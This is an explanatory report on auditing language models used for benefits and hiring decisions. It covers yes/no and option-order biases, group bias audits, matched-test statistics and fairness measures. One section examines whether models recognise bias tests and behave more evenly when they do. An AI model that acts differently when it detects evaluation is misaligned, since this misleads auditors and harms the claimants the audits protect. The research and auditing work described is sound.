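People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. Language models also have biases toward yes or no, and these can be larger than people's. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and four chatbots the same moral dilemmas in opposite wordings, such as whether someone would be wrong to do something and whether they would be wrong not to do it. Reversing the wording should reverse the answer. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between yes and no was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the chatbots, which leaned toward "no".

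The chatbots also leaned toward inaction. They recommended helping others about half the time when it meant taking a step, such as quitting a job, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. If these tendencies carried over to casework, they would favour people already receiving a benefit, because the chatbots would be more likely to answer no to "Should we stop the payments?" They would work against new applicants, who need the chatbots to answer yes and recommend a change. The tendencies may not carry over, though, because moral dilemmas, unlike benefit claims, have no eligibility rules.

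The lean toward no seems to come from post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both leans in the chatbot version but neither in the version without post-training. The comparison covers only one model family, from 2024.

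Newer models have not eliminated the problem. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, collected 1.35 million answers from ten commercial models on twenty dilemmas. Huang asked both whether the model approved and whether it opposed, switched the order of the answers, and in some runs replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. These changes help separate bias toward a word from bias toward a position in the list.

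Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had a pull toward "no" of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this and its position for 0.21, though some of the data for this model were incomplete. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost perfectly balanced when the answers were yes and no. When they were A and B, it had a pull of 0.42 toward agreeing with whatever the question proposed. A pull toward the word "no" had presumably been cancelling this out. An agency that replaced yes and no with neutral letters to remove one lean could therefore uncover another. The model would then lean toward granting a claim if asked whether to grant it, and toward refusing the claim if asked whether to refuse it.

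Huang also found that these effects were largest on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided and nearly vanished on the others. The table above shows the same pattern when the group changes instead of the wording of the question.

### Labels, definitions and the reversed question

A deployer that uses a typed decision model gives each option a short name and a definition, and the legal test belongs in the definition. For example, an option might be named "available for work" and defined by what the statute counts as availability. The model should apply the statutory definition, but it may instead apply the ordinary meaning of the name.

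Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, tested whether models follow the definitions they are given for "yes" and "no" by swapping those definitions in 1,200 questions on matters such as invoices and customer complaints. For example, "yes" now meant "No human attention is warranted." A model that followed the definitions would give the opposite word and keep the same decision. Instead, the swap changed 32.5% of Jev's decisions and 76.9% of those made by Laya, a small open model. When the options were named 0 and 1, the swap changed only 2.1% of Jev's decisions and 6.5% of Laya's.

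No agency would define yes as no, so these rates exaggerate the practical risk. Azizi and colleagues tested a more ordinary case by deleting the definitions from everyday classification questions. The accuracy of one version of Laya stayed at about 85%, which showed that it had been answering from the names. They traced the fault to a single expression in the software that writes the name into the model's input next to the definition. A similar model, Von, receives only the definition and does not have the fault.

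But Von shared a second weakness with Laya. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of a yes-or-no question, the correct answer reversed, but the models' probabilities hardly moved. Once the answers were converted back to the original question, 97% to 98% of the decisions had changed. If an agency asked "Is it false that this claimant is eligible?", a strong case would get a high probability of yes, and the software would record a refusal. Azizi and colleagues did not test Jev, and the models they tested are tiny by current standards. Larger models probably handle a simple negation better. Still, the two natural questions about a claim are whether to grant it and whether to refuse it, and a deployer can easily try both.

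Smaller changes in form can also affect a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements. According to *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), Jev's documentation describes a tendency to favour the first option in a list. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), each option that researchers added to a Jev question changed the odds between the existing options. An agency that adds "refer for more evidence" to "approve" and "deny" may therefore also change the odds of approval relative to denial.

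### The audit of twelve models

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde published *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, the first audit to compare many typed decision models on questions about social groups, in November 2026. They tested eight typed models and four ordinary language models, and ran one of the ordinary models again with its reasoning switched off. The 13 set-ups made 126,000 decisions each, for a total of 1,638,000.

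Most of the questions came from BBQ, a collection of short passages about people from different groups. One passage describes a neighbourhood with a rich part and a poor part. The question is "What group of people uses drugs?", and the options are poor people, rich people and "Can't answer". "Can't answer" is correct because the passage gives no evidence either way. Laya gave "poor people" a probability of 0.83. Other passages contain the answer to their question.

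The researchers asked every BBQ question twice, swapping the first two options the second time. They also took 1,508 sentence pairs from a collection called CrowS-Pairs and asked whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2, then swapped the sentences and asked again.

| Model | BBQ choices changed by the swap (range over 11 categories) | Picks the stereotypical sentence when it comes first | Picks it when it comes second |
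|---|---|---|---|
| Von | 0.0% | 43% | 59% |
| Jev | 0.1–2.1% | 73% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 2.5–6.4% | 83% | 81% |
| Clef | 5.4–9.5% | 79% | 60% |
| Laya | 22.2–32.9% | 40% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2–67.2% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.3–72.6% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The last two columns give the average probability. Von, Jev, Clef and Laya are typed models, and the other three are ordinary language models told to reply with a letter.

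Random variation cannot explain the changes, because only 0.52% of the BBQ decisions changed when the researchers reran ten of the set-ups with the questions shuffled. Von scored zero because its design makes the order of the options irrelevant. Jev's low rate is harder to interpret, because it chose "Can't answer" so often that it gave few other answers that could change. On other questions, *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that Jev lost many more of its correct answers when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated, even where its overall accuracy stayed stable.

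Qwen3.5-9B answered yes to almost every question about the sentence pairs, and Qwen3.5-0.8B answered no to almost every one. This is why the bottom two rows look like extreme sensitivity to order. Averaged over both orders, each model scores 50% and looks neutral. An auditor who tried only one order would wrongly conclude either that the model always picked the stereotype or that it never did.

### What abstention hides

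A model abstains when it answers that it does not have enough information. This is often the right answer in casework, but it can make the model look fairer than it is.

BBQ's standard score for passages that don't contain the answer runs from −100 to 100. Zero means no lean, and a positive score means the model's errors lean toward the stereotype. The formula multiplies the lean among the model's choices by the share of questions on which it did not abstain. A model that abstains 99.5% of the time can therefore score at most 0.5, even if all its choices follow the stereotype. Jev abstained on 99.5% of these questions, and most of its scores were close to zero.

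Jev's probabilities were less neutral than its final choices. When asked which of two people, a judge or a line cook, spoke proper English, Jev gave a probability of 0.64 to abstaining, 0.36 to the judge and 0.00 to the cook. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted probabilities instead of final choices, Jev's score moved toward the stereotype in all eleven categories.

This matters when a deployer requires a yes or a no. If software dropped the abstention and normalised the remaining probabilities, the judge would get 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.00), or practically 100%. Asking the question again with only two options might give a less extreme result, since the list of options affects the probabilities. But when another test cited by the audit removed the abstain option from questions of this kind, the model picked the stereotype with an average confidence of 0.79.

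When a model abstains, somebody must also gather more evidence or decide the case by hand while the claimant waits. If the model abstains more often on one group's files, perhaps because those files contain less information, that group waits longer even if its final approval rate is the same.

The audit suggests that a deployer who sends low-confidence answers to an official would catch unstable answers but miss many of the biased ones. Confidence was lower on answers that changed with the order in 79 of 82 comparisons. But for Clef and its smaller version, Clef-flash, the stereotyped lean was usually stronger among the confident answers.

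### Switching reasoning off

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The audit ran Qwen3.5-9B both ways.

| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ choices changed by the order swap | 40.2–67.2% | 17.9–26.7% |
| BBQ stereotype score, age | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| BBQ stereotype score, religion | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Judged that a person in a moral dilemma did right | 93.3% | 1.6% |
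| Median time per decision | 8.3 seconds | 0.017 seconds |

Without reasoning, the model was steadier and about 500 times faster, but its errors followed stereotypes about age and religion more closely. It also approved of almost nobody in the moral dilemmas, whereas with reasoning it had approved of nearly everyone. gpt-oss-20B also reasons before it answers, yet the swap changed at most 6.4% of its choices in any category. Mozo Quesada and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning causes the instability of the ordinary language models is therefore too general.

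Huang's results for larger commercial models were in the opposite direction. Substantial reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's pull toward "no" from 0.91 to about 0.2. It halved GPT-5.6-Luna's hidden pull toward agreement but did not change the visible yes-no balance, so a simpler test would have missed the improvement. Models also may not write out any reasoning when asked to. At its low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote none on 99% of requests. The effect of reasoning apparently has to be measured for each model and setting.

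### What the benchmarks show about real claims

The audit is good evidence that the layout of a question can determine a model's answer, but much weaker evidence of how a model would treat real claimants. The reasons differ between the audit's three collections of questions.

BBQ did show widespread stereotyping. Of 143 scores (13 set-ups in 11 categories), 97 differed reliably from zero, and 94 of those followed the stereotype. Clef-flash scored 59.6 on disability. But BBQ consists of short English templates about American social groups, written for the models of 2022, with no rules, entitlement or case file. The highest scores also come from passages written to leave out the answer. On questions about rich and poor people, Clef-flash scored 42.0 on those passages and only 3.1 on the ones that contained the answer. If the same pattern holds for claims, stereotypes will cause most of their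 harm in sparse or ambiguous files, which are also the ones most likely to be near the threshold.

CrowS-Pairs, as the audit used it, does not measure prejudice very well. The audit asked which sentence is more stereotypical, so a model that picks the stereotypical sentence has answered correctly. The 82% result for gpt-oss-20B is more likely a sign that the model understood the question than genuine endorsement of stereotypes, which is how the audit describes it.

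The third collection, SilverSpoon, contains 3,000 dilemmas about people in need, such as a farm worker who illegally draws water from a public well. Richer and poorer annotators had judged whether each person did right. The audit found that five of the eight typed models agreed more with the poorer annotators, by 3.6 to 9.0 percentage points. The poorer annotators were also stricter. A program that answered "no" to every dilemma would match 64.1% of their judgements and 55.0% of the richer annotators' judgements, a gap of 9.1 points. The five models all answered "no" to most dilemmas, so a general lean toward "no", unrelated to either group, could account for much of the difference.

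### Whether written reasons explain the answer

A typed decision model gives no reasons, while a general model usually explains its answer in a fluent paragraph. There are good grounds to doubt that this paragraph describes how the model reached its answer.

If the prompt asks for a yes or no followed by an explanation, the model has already given its answer when it begins to explain, so the explanation cannot have influenced the answer unless the model reasoned beforehand. The prompt about humanities grants used this order.

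The reasoning a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, but it may not reveal everything else that influenced it. Qwen3.5-9B typically wrote about 4,096 tokens per decision, or several pages of text, and still answered yes whichever of the two sentences came first, so the comparison between them did not determine the answer.

Free-text answers at least avoid models' tendency to favor particular words and positions. In another part of his study, Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the answers. The two classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time, which establishes what the models decided but not why they decided it.

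A deployer can test a model's stated reasons by changing one detail in a file. Suppose changing a claimant's name changes the recommendation from approve to deny, but both explanations discuss only the work history. An official could confirm that every sentence in both explanations matches the file and still not learn that the name changed the recommendation.

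## How differences between groups are measured

To learn whether a model treats a group differently, an auditor has to run matched tests on many case files, changing only a sign of group membership in each, such as a name or a stated race. Since nothing else differs, a consistent gap in the answers must come from that sign. Changing the name in a single file shows only whether that one answer depended on the name.

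Economists used this method on employers long before anyone used it on language models. In the classic example, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used fictitious résumés with equal qualifications and racially suggestive names, and found that callback rates differed substantially, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) recounts. Models are much easier to test than employers because an auditor can put thousands of questions to them in an afternoon.

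### The matched test of Tamkin and colleagues

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) built a matched test for yes-or-no decisions that other researchers still use. They worked at Anthropic and tested the company's model, Claude 2.0.

To cover uses that did not exist yet, the researchers had a language model list decisions that people might one day put to a model. It generated 96 topics and a template for each. Each template was a paragraph about a person, with blanks for age, race and gender, and ended in a yes-or-no question. The researchers read all 96 and removed any that broke their rules, for example by describing a child. Of the 70 they kept, 17 concerned government or law, including welfare benefits, public housing, work visas and parole.

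In every question, yes had to be the good outcome for the person. A higher probability of yes then always meant better treatment, so the researchers could combine answers about visas with answers about loans. However, the test provides little evidence about questions such as "Should we stop the payments?", where a general lean toward no would help the claimant.

Each template also had to lean toward yes but include some reasons against. In one, the question is whether a firm should offer a job to an accountant who has an excellent degree and glowing references but little experience, and who would need costly training.

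The researchers filled each template with every combination of nine ages (20 to 100), three genders and five racial groups, which produced 135 versions of each template and 9,450 questions in all. In a second set, they kept the age as a number but replaced the stated race and gender with a name, such as Jalen Washington, and matching pronouns. They asked the model to answer "yes" or "no" and recorded the probability of each answer.

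### The formula, worked on one template

Tamkin and colleagues converted each probability of yes into log-odds, the scale on which a push of a given size counts the same anywhere, and fitted this equation:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

It is a mixed-effects model, so it estimates both the average effect of a trait across all templates and how far each template departs from that average. The accountant template illustrates this with invented numbers.

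Suppose the candidate is a 60-year-old white man, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" a probability of 0.29. The log-odds of "yes" are ln(0.70 / 0.29) = 0.88. For a 60-year-old Black man with the same record, the probabilities are 0.78 and 0.21, so the log-odds are ln(0.78 / 0.21) = 1.31. On this template, changing the candidate from white to Black raises the log-odds of "yes" by 0.43.

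Now suppose that over all 70 templates the white man averages 0.60, and that being Black adds 0.35 on average. The Black accountant's 1.31 then splits into four parts:

1.31 = 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.28 + 0.08

| Symbol | Meaning | For the Black accountant |
|---|---|---|
| y | The log-odds of yes | 1.31 |
| X | The person's traits, coded as numbers | Black = 1; every other trait = 0 |
| β | The average over all templates: a starting value, plus an effect for each trait | 0.60 and 0.35 |
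| Z | Which template this is, alone and combined with each trait | Accountant = 1; accountant and Black = 1 |
| u | How far this template departs from the averages | 0.28 and 0.08 |
| ε | Whatever the other terms leave unexplained | 0 |

In practice, the software treats part of each template's departure as noise, so it would shrink 0.28 and 0.08 slightly and put the difference in ε.

The starting value is for a white man of 60, and every effect in β is a comparison with him. The researchers call these effects discrimination scores. A score of zero means no difference, a positive score means better treatment than his, and a score of +1.0 would raise a 50% chance of yes to 73%. Age is entered as the distance from 60 in standard deviations, which are about 26 years each for these nine ages. The effect of age is therefore a straight line, so the score must change by the same amount between 34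 and 60 as between 60 and 86.

Because every template appears with every combination of traits, an auditor can measure these differences without special software by subtracting the baseline man's log-odds from everyone else's and averaging the results. Tamkin and colleagues tried this and got very similar estimates.

A discrimination score does not measure how many decisions would change, because that also depends on the threshold for a yes. Both accountants get a yes at a threshold of 50%, but only the Black accountant does at 75%.

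### What they found in Claude 2.0

With no instruction against discrimination in the prompt, Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and all four other racial groups over white people. It was less favourable to older people. The preference for Black over white candidates appeared in almost all 70 decisions. Rewriting the templates changed the size of the effects but not their direction. An anxious, emotional style made them larger, and a formal bulleted list made them smaller. A later section covers the instructions that reduced these gaps.

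The racial effects were much smaller when a name replaced the stated race, and for Black candidates the effect was no longer statistically significant. The "Black" names may not have signaled race clearly to Claude 2.0, since human raters linked only 58% of them to Black people, compared with 100% of the white and Asian names. The smaller effects therefore do not establish that the model responded only to explicit labels.

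Tamkin and colleagues guessed at two possible causes but tested neither. The people who rated answers during post-training may have had different preferences from the average American voter, or the model may have over-applied training examples meant to counter racism and sexism. Claude 2.0 is now three years old and its scores are out of date, but they show that a model's bias is not always against the groups that have traditionally faced discrimination.

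### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

An agency also needs to know how its real claimants fare. The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable recommendation. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group.

American regulators use a rule of thumb for this ratio in employment. They generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability, and it was written for hiring tests, not for benefits.

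The previous section described two groups with equally good cases, one of which loses 0.2 in log-odds because of how its files are written. The rule gives very different results for that same loss depending on how hard it is to get a yes.

| | Half of the first group gets a yes | Few people get a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, first group | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Selection rate, second group | 42.1% | 4.5% |
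| Gap in percentage points | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| Impact ratio | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Four-fifths rule | Passes | Fails |
| Second group's refusal rate divided by the first's | 1.16 | 1.02 |

The left-hand column passes, although more than three times as many people lose their yes because of the push there as in the right-hand column. Comparing refusals instead of approvals makes the left-hand column look worse. Both ratios are correct, but a deployer who can choose between them can usually find a flattering one. Publishing the selection rates and the number of people in each group avoids this problem, because anyone can then calculate the rest.

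The guidelines that contain the rule may be rescinded, though its arithmetic would remain just as useful to auditors. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but that no final rule had yet appeared.

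### Wrongful refusals and the conflict between measures

The wrongful refusal rate is the share of entitled people who get a no. Unlike the selection rate, it depends on whether people were entitled to a yes. By this measure, groups are treated equally when entitled people in each group are equally likely to be refused.

This is harder to measure, because the agency has to know who was entitled. The best method is probably to have experienced officials make new decisions on a sample of cases from the full files, without seeing the recommendations. Old decisions are a poor substitute, because if officials used to refuse one group too often, the agency will count many of those wrongful refusals as correct.

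An agency generally cannot have both equal selection rates and equal error rates if the groups differ in the share of people entitled to a benefit. Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B are entitled, perhaps because group B has more people who arrived recently and have not yet paid in for long enough. If a tool wrongly refuses 10% of entitled people and wrongly approves 10% of the rest in both groups, it approves 58% of group A and 34% of group B.

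| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Entitled | 600 | 300 |
| Entitled and approved | 540 | 270 |
| Not entitled but approved | 40 | 70 |
| Selection rate | 58% | 34% |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 14% | 5% |

The error rates are identical, yet the impact ratio is 0.59, far below the four-fifths threshold. To raise group B's approval rate to group A's 58%, the tool would have to approve 240 more people, but only 30 of those it refused in group B are entitled. At least 210 of the new approvals would be wrong, raising the wrongful approval rate from 10% to 40%. Lowering group A's approval rate to 34% would be worse, because the tool would have to refuse at least 200 more entitled people. It would then be refusing 43% of those entitled in group A.

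The algebra is short. Let e be the share of a group that is entitled, r the wrongful refusal rate and a the wrongful approval rate:

selection rate = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)a

If r and a are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is

(e₁ − e₂)(1 − r − a)

The gap here is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percentage points. It is zero only if the same share of each group is entitled or if r + a = 1. If r + a = 1, the tool is useless, because entitled people are no more likely to get a yes than people who are not entitled. Even a perfect tool would leave a gap of 30 points.

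The last row of the table shows another conflict, which arises only when decisions are imperfect. The two groups have equal error rates, but a refusal in group A is about three times as likely to be wrong as a refusal in group B. An official who learned this from experience might sensibly check group A's refusals more carefully, and would then be treating the groups differently.

For a benefit with rules set by law, the wrongful refusal rate seems the better main measure, because equal selection rates could require the agency to refuse people who are legally entitled to payment. Selection rates are still worth calculating because they don't require a second decision on each case, and a large gap between groups is a good reason to check whether entitlement differs. Selection rates matter more in hiring, because nobody is entitled to an interview and employers rarely learn how rejected candidates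 would have done.

### How many files a test needs

Small samples can produce a gap by luck or hide a real one. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to detect a difference between two selection rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing the difference if it exists. For 50% against 42%:

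n = 7.84 × (0.2500 + 0.2436) / 0.0064 ≈ 605

So the auditor needs about 600 people per group. For rates of 6.7% and 4.5%, the auditor needs about 1,700 per group, even though only that gap fails the four-fifths rule. A small agency might not see 1,700 claimants from a minority group even over several years.

A matched test can manage with far fewer files, because each file is compared with its own twin. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses a method called McNemar's test, which ignores every pair in which both twins got the same answer. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the first group's version got a yes, and c the number in which only the second group's did:

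χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A χ² above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose an auditor runs 150 pairs and the swap changes 16 answers, 14 against the second group and 2 in its favour. The gap is 8 percentage points, the same as before, and χ² is 11² / 16 = 7.6. About 150 pairs provide as much evidence as 1,200 separate files, provided the model otherwise answers consistently.

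When a model's answer changes after an auditor swaps the name in a file, the change may not be caused by the name, because models sometimes change their answer even when the prompt stays the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) argue that an auditor should first measure how often this happens, which they call the "noise floor". They cite earlier work in which six medical models changed their action in 2.5% to 23.7% of identical reruns. If swapping the name changes 10% of answers and rerunning the same file changes 9%, the name has had little effect. Young and Matthews also acknowledge that one of their own studies, with six patient cases, was too small to rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations, although it found no reliable difference.

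Repeating questions about the same situations does not make up for too few situations. Tamkin and colleagues asked 9,450 questions about only 70 situations, so they would miss a model's odd behavior in any other situation, however many ages they tried.

Testing many groups at once increases the risk of finding differences that are due to chance. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planned 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage. At the usual 5% level, about two of those would look significant by luck alone, so they applied a stricter standard to the whole set. They also planted artificial disparities in their triage data to see whether their method would find them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. More auditors should run this check, since it shows how large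 a gap could go undetected when an audit finds "no difference".

Even careful matching can accidentally give groups different applications. This happened in one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study, where an apparent effect of −0.32 shrank to −0.01 when they compared names on the same applications.

### What matched tests miss

A name is a limited signal of group membership. It can suggest class or religion as well as race, and if an auditor uses only one name per group, an effect specific to that name will look like a group effect. Real files also contain other signs of group membership, such as dialect, a foreign qualification or a long career break for childcare.

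A test's result can depend on how it signals the user's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for health, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a name, dialect, earlier chats or an explicit statement, and measured how each signal changed the answers. The changes for Black and white users correlated at 0.98 when the kind of signal was the same, but the changes for a single group correlated at only 0.66 across different kinds. In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some signals and white users with others. An agency that tests only names therefore cannot assume that its results hold for other signals.

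Signals other than a name vary in how much they affect a model's judgements. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that graded call-centre staff. Changing a name to suggest another ethnicity altered 6.0% of judgements and adding cultural cues altered 9.7%, but differences in speaking style had little effect. These percentages are evidence of bias only to the extent that they exceed the rate at which the models' judgements change when these signals stay the same.

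An auditor can rewrite a claimant's statement in another dialect, though it is hard to be sure that the meaning has stayed the same. Testing the effect of a gap in employment for childcare is even harder, because the gap may be relevant to the decision. Swapping "Emily" for "Greg" leaves the gap in both files, so a model that penalizes everyone for gaps will pass the test and still refuse more women, because women have these gaps more often.

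The prompts are usually unlike casework, too. Tamkin and colleagues described each person in a tidy paragraph, with no statute, contradictory evidence or 80-page transcript. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, argue that fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice bias tests don't reflect real use and that current models increasingly get top marks on them. The layout of the answers is another arbitrary choice. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), which reuses the questions of Tamkin and colleagues, counts ten interchangeable ways to display the options, so it uses none of them. The choice is easier for a deployer, which can test the exact prompt it plans to use.

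Averages can hide opposite errors. If a model adds 0.4 in log-odds for Black women and subtracts 0.4 for Black men, its average score for Black people is zero. Tamkin and colleagues did not measure combinations of race and gender. Errors can also cancel across topics, if a model favors a group on housing and disfavors it on visas, so the u terms deserve as much attention as β. Errors between individuals can cancel too. If swapping race changes 100 answers, 50 in each direction, then 100 people got a different answer because of their race, but the selection rates are equal and McNemar's test detects no difference.

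It is unclear whether a recommendation should stay the same when only a person's age or disability changes. The 70 decisions include military enlistment, organ transplants and adoption, and each template appears with ages up to 100. Some of Claude 2.0's lower scores for older people may therefore reflect considerations that a human official could lawfully weigh. Disability is harder to test because a claim for disability benefit requires a decision about the disability itself, so a file with the disability removed is no longer a matched claim. Auditors can still make narrower swaps, such as between two conditions that limit a person's work equally, but they will need an expert to identify such conditions.

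Finally, a matched test measures only the model's answer, not what the official does next or whether claimants from one group submit less complete files. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which proposes a more efficient way to audit models, acknowledges that a model can satisfy a fairness measure and still cause substantial harm that the measure does not capture. The method's guarantees also hold only for the kind of cases and the version of the model tested, which is a limitation when suppliers replace models every few months.

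### Whether models recognise the tests

Language models are trained on a lot of text about bias tests, so a model may detect that two applications differing only in the applicant's name are a test. If it then treats groups more equally than it otherwise would, the results will not carry over to real claims.

There is some evidence that the wording of a bias test can change its results. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open models to refer to a person with some physical trait, such as long hair. The models used "they" more and "he" less when the prompt mentioned gender or read like a test instruction. Gao and Kreiss call this "testing mode", a term for the change in behaviour, not for a hidden state of the model. The models were small, and choosing a pronoun is very different from deciding a claim.

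Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, came closer to public services. He gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education and asked them to divide $10,000. When the requests in a prompt differed only in the name, the models mostly split the money equally, and the gap between racial groups was $36. When each name came with a different story, so that no single prompt looked like a test, the gap was $121. (Rotating the names through the stories means that the effect of race can still be calculated over the whole set.)

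Recognition is one explanation of that difference, but Vohra and Ravikiran's results suggest a simpler one, that the models were perhaps just ranking identical applications equally, as they should. The researchers showed five current models four candidates at a time and asked for a ranking, with ties allowed. The models tied the candidates every time, whether the candidates differed only in a name signalling race or only in a hobby or a neighbourhood.

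When an open question asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models called the obvious tests fairness or bias tests 89% of the time, compared with 2% for the disguised version. When the question included a list of possible purposes, the figure for the disguised version rose to 70%. The list was probably suggesting the answer, because the figure also rose to 74% for prompts with no racial contrast.

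Recognising a test is also different from acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) makes this distinction and cites recent work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when they remarked that they were being tested. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised tests, which the models hardly ever identified unprompted, no racial gap remained under the stricter standard either. That is mildly reassuring, though the lending and triage tests among them were too imprecise to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk reported.

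Finding no gap between groups is weak evidence of equal treatment if the model can easily recognise the test as a test for bias. A gap that disfavours a minority on such a test deserves more weight, because the model should be less likely to show bias when the test is obvious. A gap in a minority's favour is ambiguous, since a model that recognises the test might overcorrect. Overcorrection could partly explain why Claude 2.0's racial effects were larger when race was stated than when it was suggested by names.

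With most casework tools, the model is less likely to recognize a test. The recognition figures come from prompts that put four candidates side by side, whereas a benefits tool normally processes one file at a time, without the matching version under a different name. An agency can take closed cases of varying strength, change the names at random, mix them in with ordinary work and send each version through the live system separately. These files have very few signs of being a test, and they include the statutes, transcripts and clutter that the published tests leave out.

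## What tests have found in hiring, benefits and other services

Researchers have tested language models far more often on hiring than on benefits. Most tests of recent models find either no clear difference between groups or a small advantage for women and Black candidates. Far fewer studies include disabled candidates, who did worse on average in the largest test. Very little of the evidence on benefits comes from real case files.

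### Choosing between two job candidates

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked 29 models to choose between fictitious job candidates. The test covered 177 occupations, which account for nearly half of US employment, and each model made 70,800 choices.

The researchers used official data on the education, experience and skills that each occupation requires to generate 100 candidates per occupation. GPT-4o helped turn each candidate's data into a résumé. They then made eight versions of every résumé, one for each combination of sex, race (Black or White) and disability (reported or not), and stated these traits in a block of personal information. Each model received two résumés and the job's requirements, and had to answer "1" or "2".

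The two candidates normally had different qualifications, so this was not a matched test of the usual kind. But the researchers had generated every qualification as a number, so a regression could separate the effect of each qualification from the effect of each trait. These are the results for the 20 models with post-training:

| Candidate's trait | Effect in log-odds | How often models chose the candidate | Wins per 100 contests with an equally qualified opponent | Equivalent in education |
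|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman (against man) | +0.119 | 13% more | 53 | 12 months more |
| Black (against White) | +0.079 | 8% more | 52 | 8 months more |
| Disabled (against non-disabled) | −0.066 | 6% less | 48 | 6–7 months less |

All 20 models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. On average, the models penalised disabled candidates, though some favoured them. Work experience had a much larger effect than any of these traits. One extra year added 0.52 to the log-odds, more than four times the effect of being a woman. A candidate's group would therefore rarely outweigh a clear difference in experience, but it could affect the choice between similarly qualified candidates.

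The effects are roughly additive. On these averages, a disabled woman would still have a slight advantage over a non-disabled man of the same race, while a disabled White man would have the disability penalty and no advantage to offset it.

The disability penalty was larger when the model had less information about the candidate. Résumés with no work experience also lacked the descriptions of past work that would have shown the candidate's general skills. On these résumés the penalty rose from about 7% to 11%, and the advantage for women fell from about 15% to 10%. Economists call this pattern statistical discrimination, in which an employer who knows little about a person relies on assumptions about the person's group. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the models' assumptions were accurate. The disability penalty was also larger in occupations that employ more disabled people, at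 about 9% where their share was highest and 4% where it was lowest.

The résumés did not specify the disability or whether it affected the job, so it is hard to know how the models would treat a more specific disclosure. The models also had to choose between two people, which is a different task from giving a yes-or-no answer about one. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, date from 2025.

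### Comparison with human employers

Wang and colleagues compared the models' choices with employers' positive responses to fictitious applicants in 169 field experiments from 2005 to 2020.

| Group | Human employers | Models with post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black candidates, compared with White | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

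(The figure for Black candidates is 9% here and 8% above because the researchers averaged the models in a different way.)

The comparison is imperfect because field experiments usually suggest race through a name and let the employer decide whether to reply, while the models read a stated race and had to choose someone. The human figure also depends heavily on which experiments are used. In a large one at Fortune 500 companies, Black applicants received only about 9% fewer positive responses, and in one on disability the gap was 26%. The change of direction on race holds with any of these benchmarks, but the size of the improvement depends on which one is used.

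### What post-training changes

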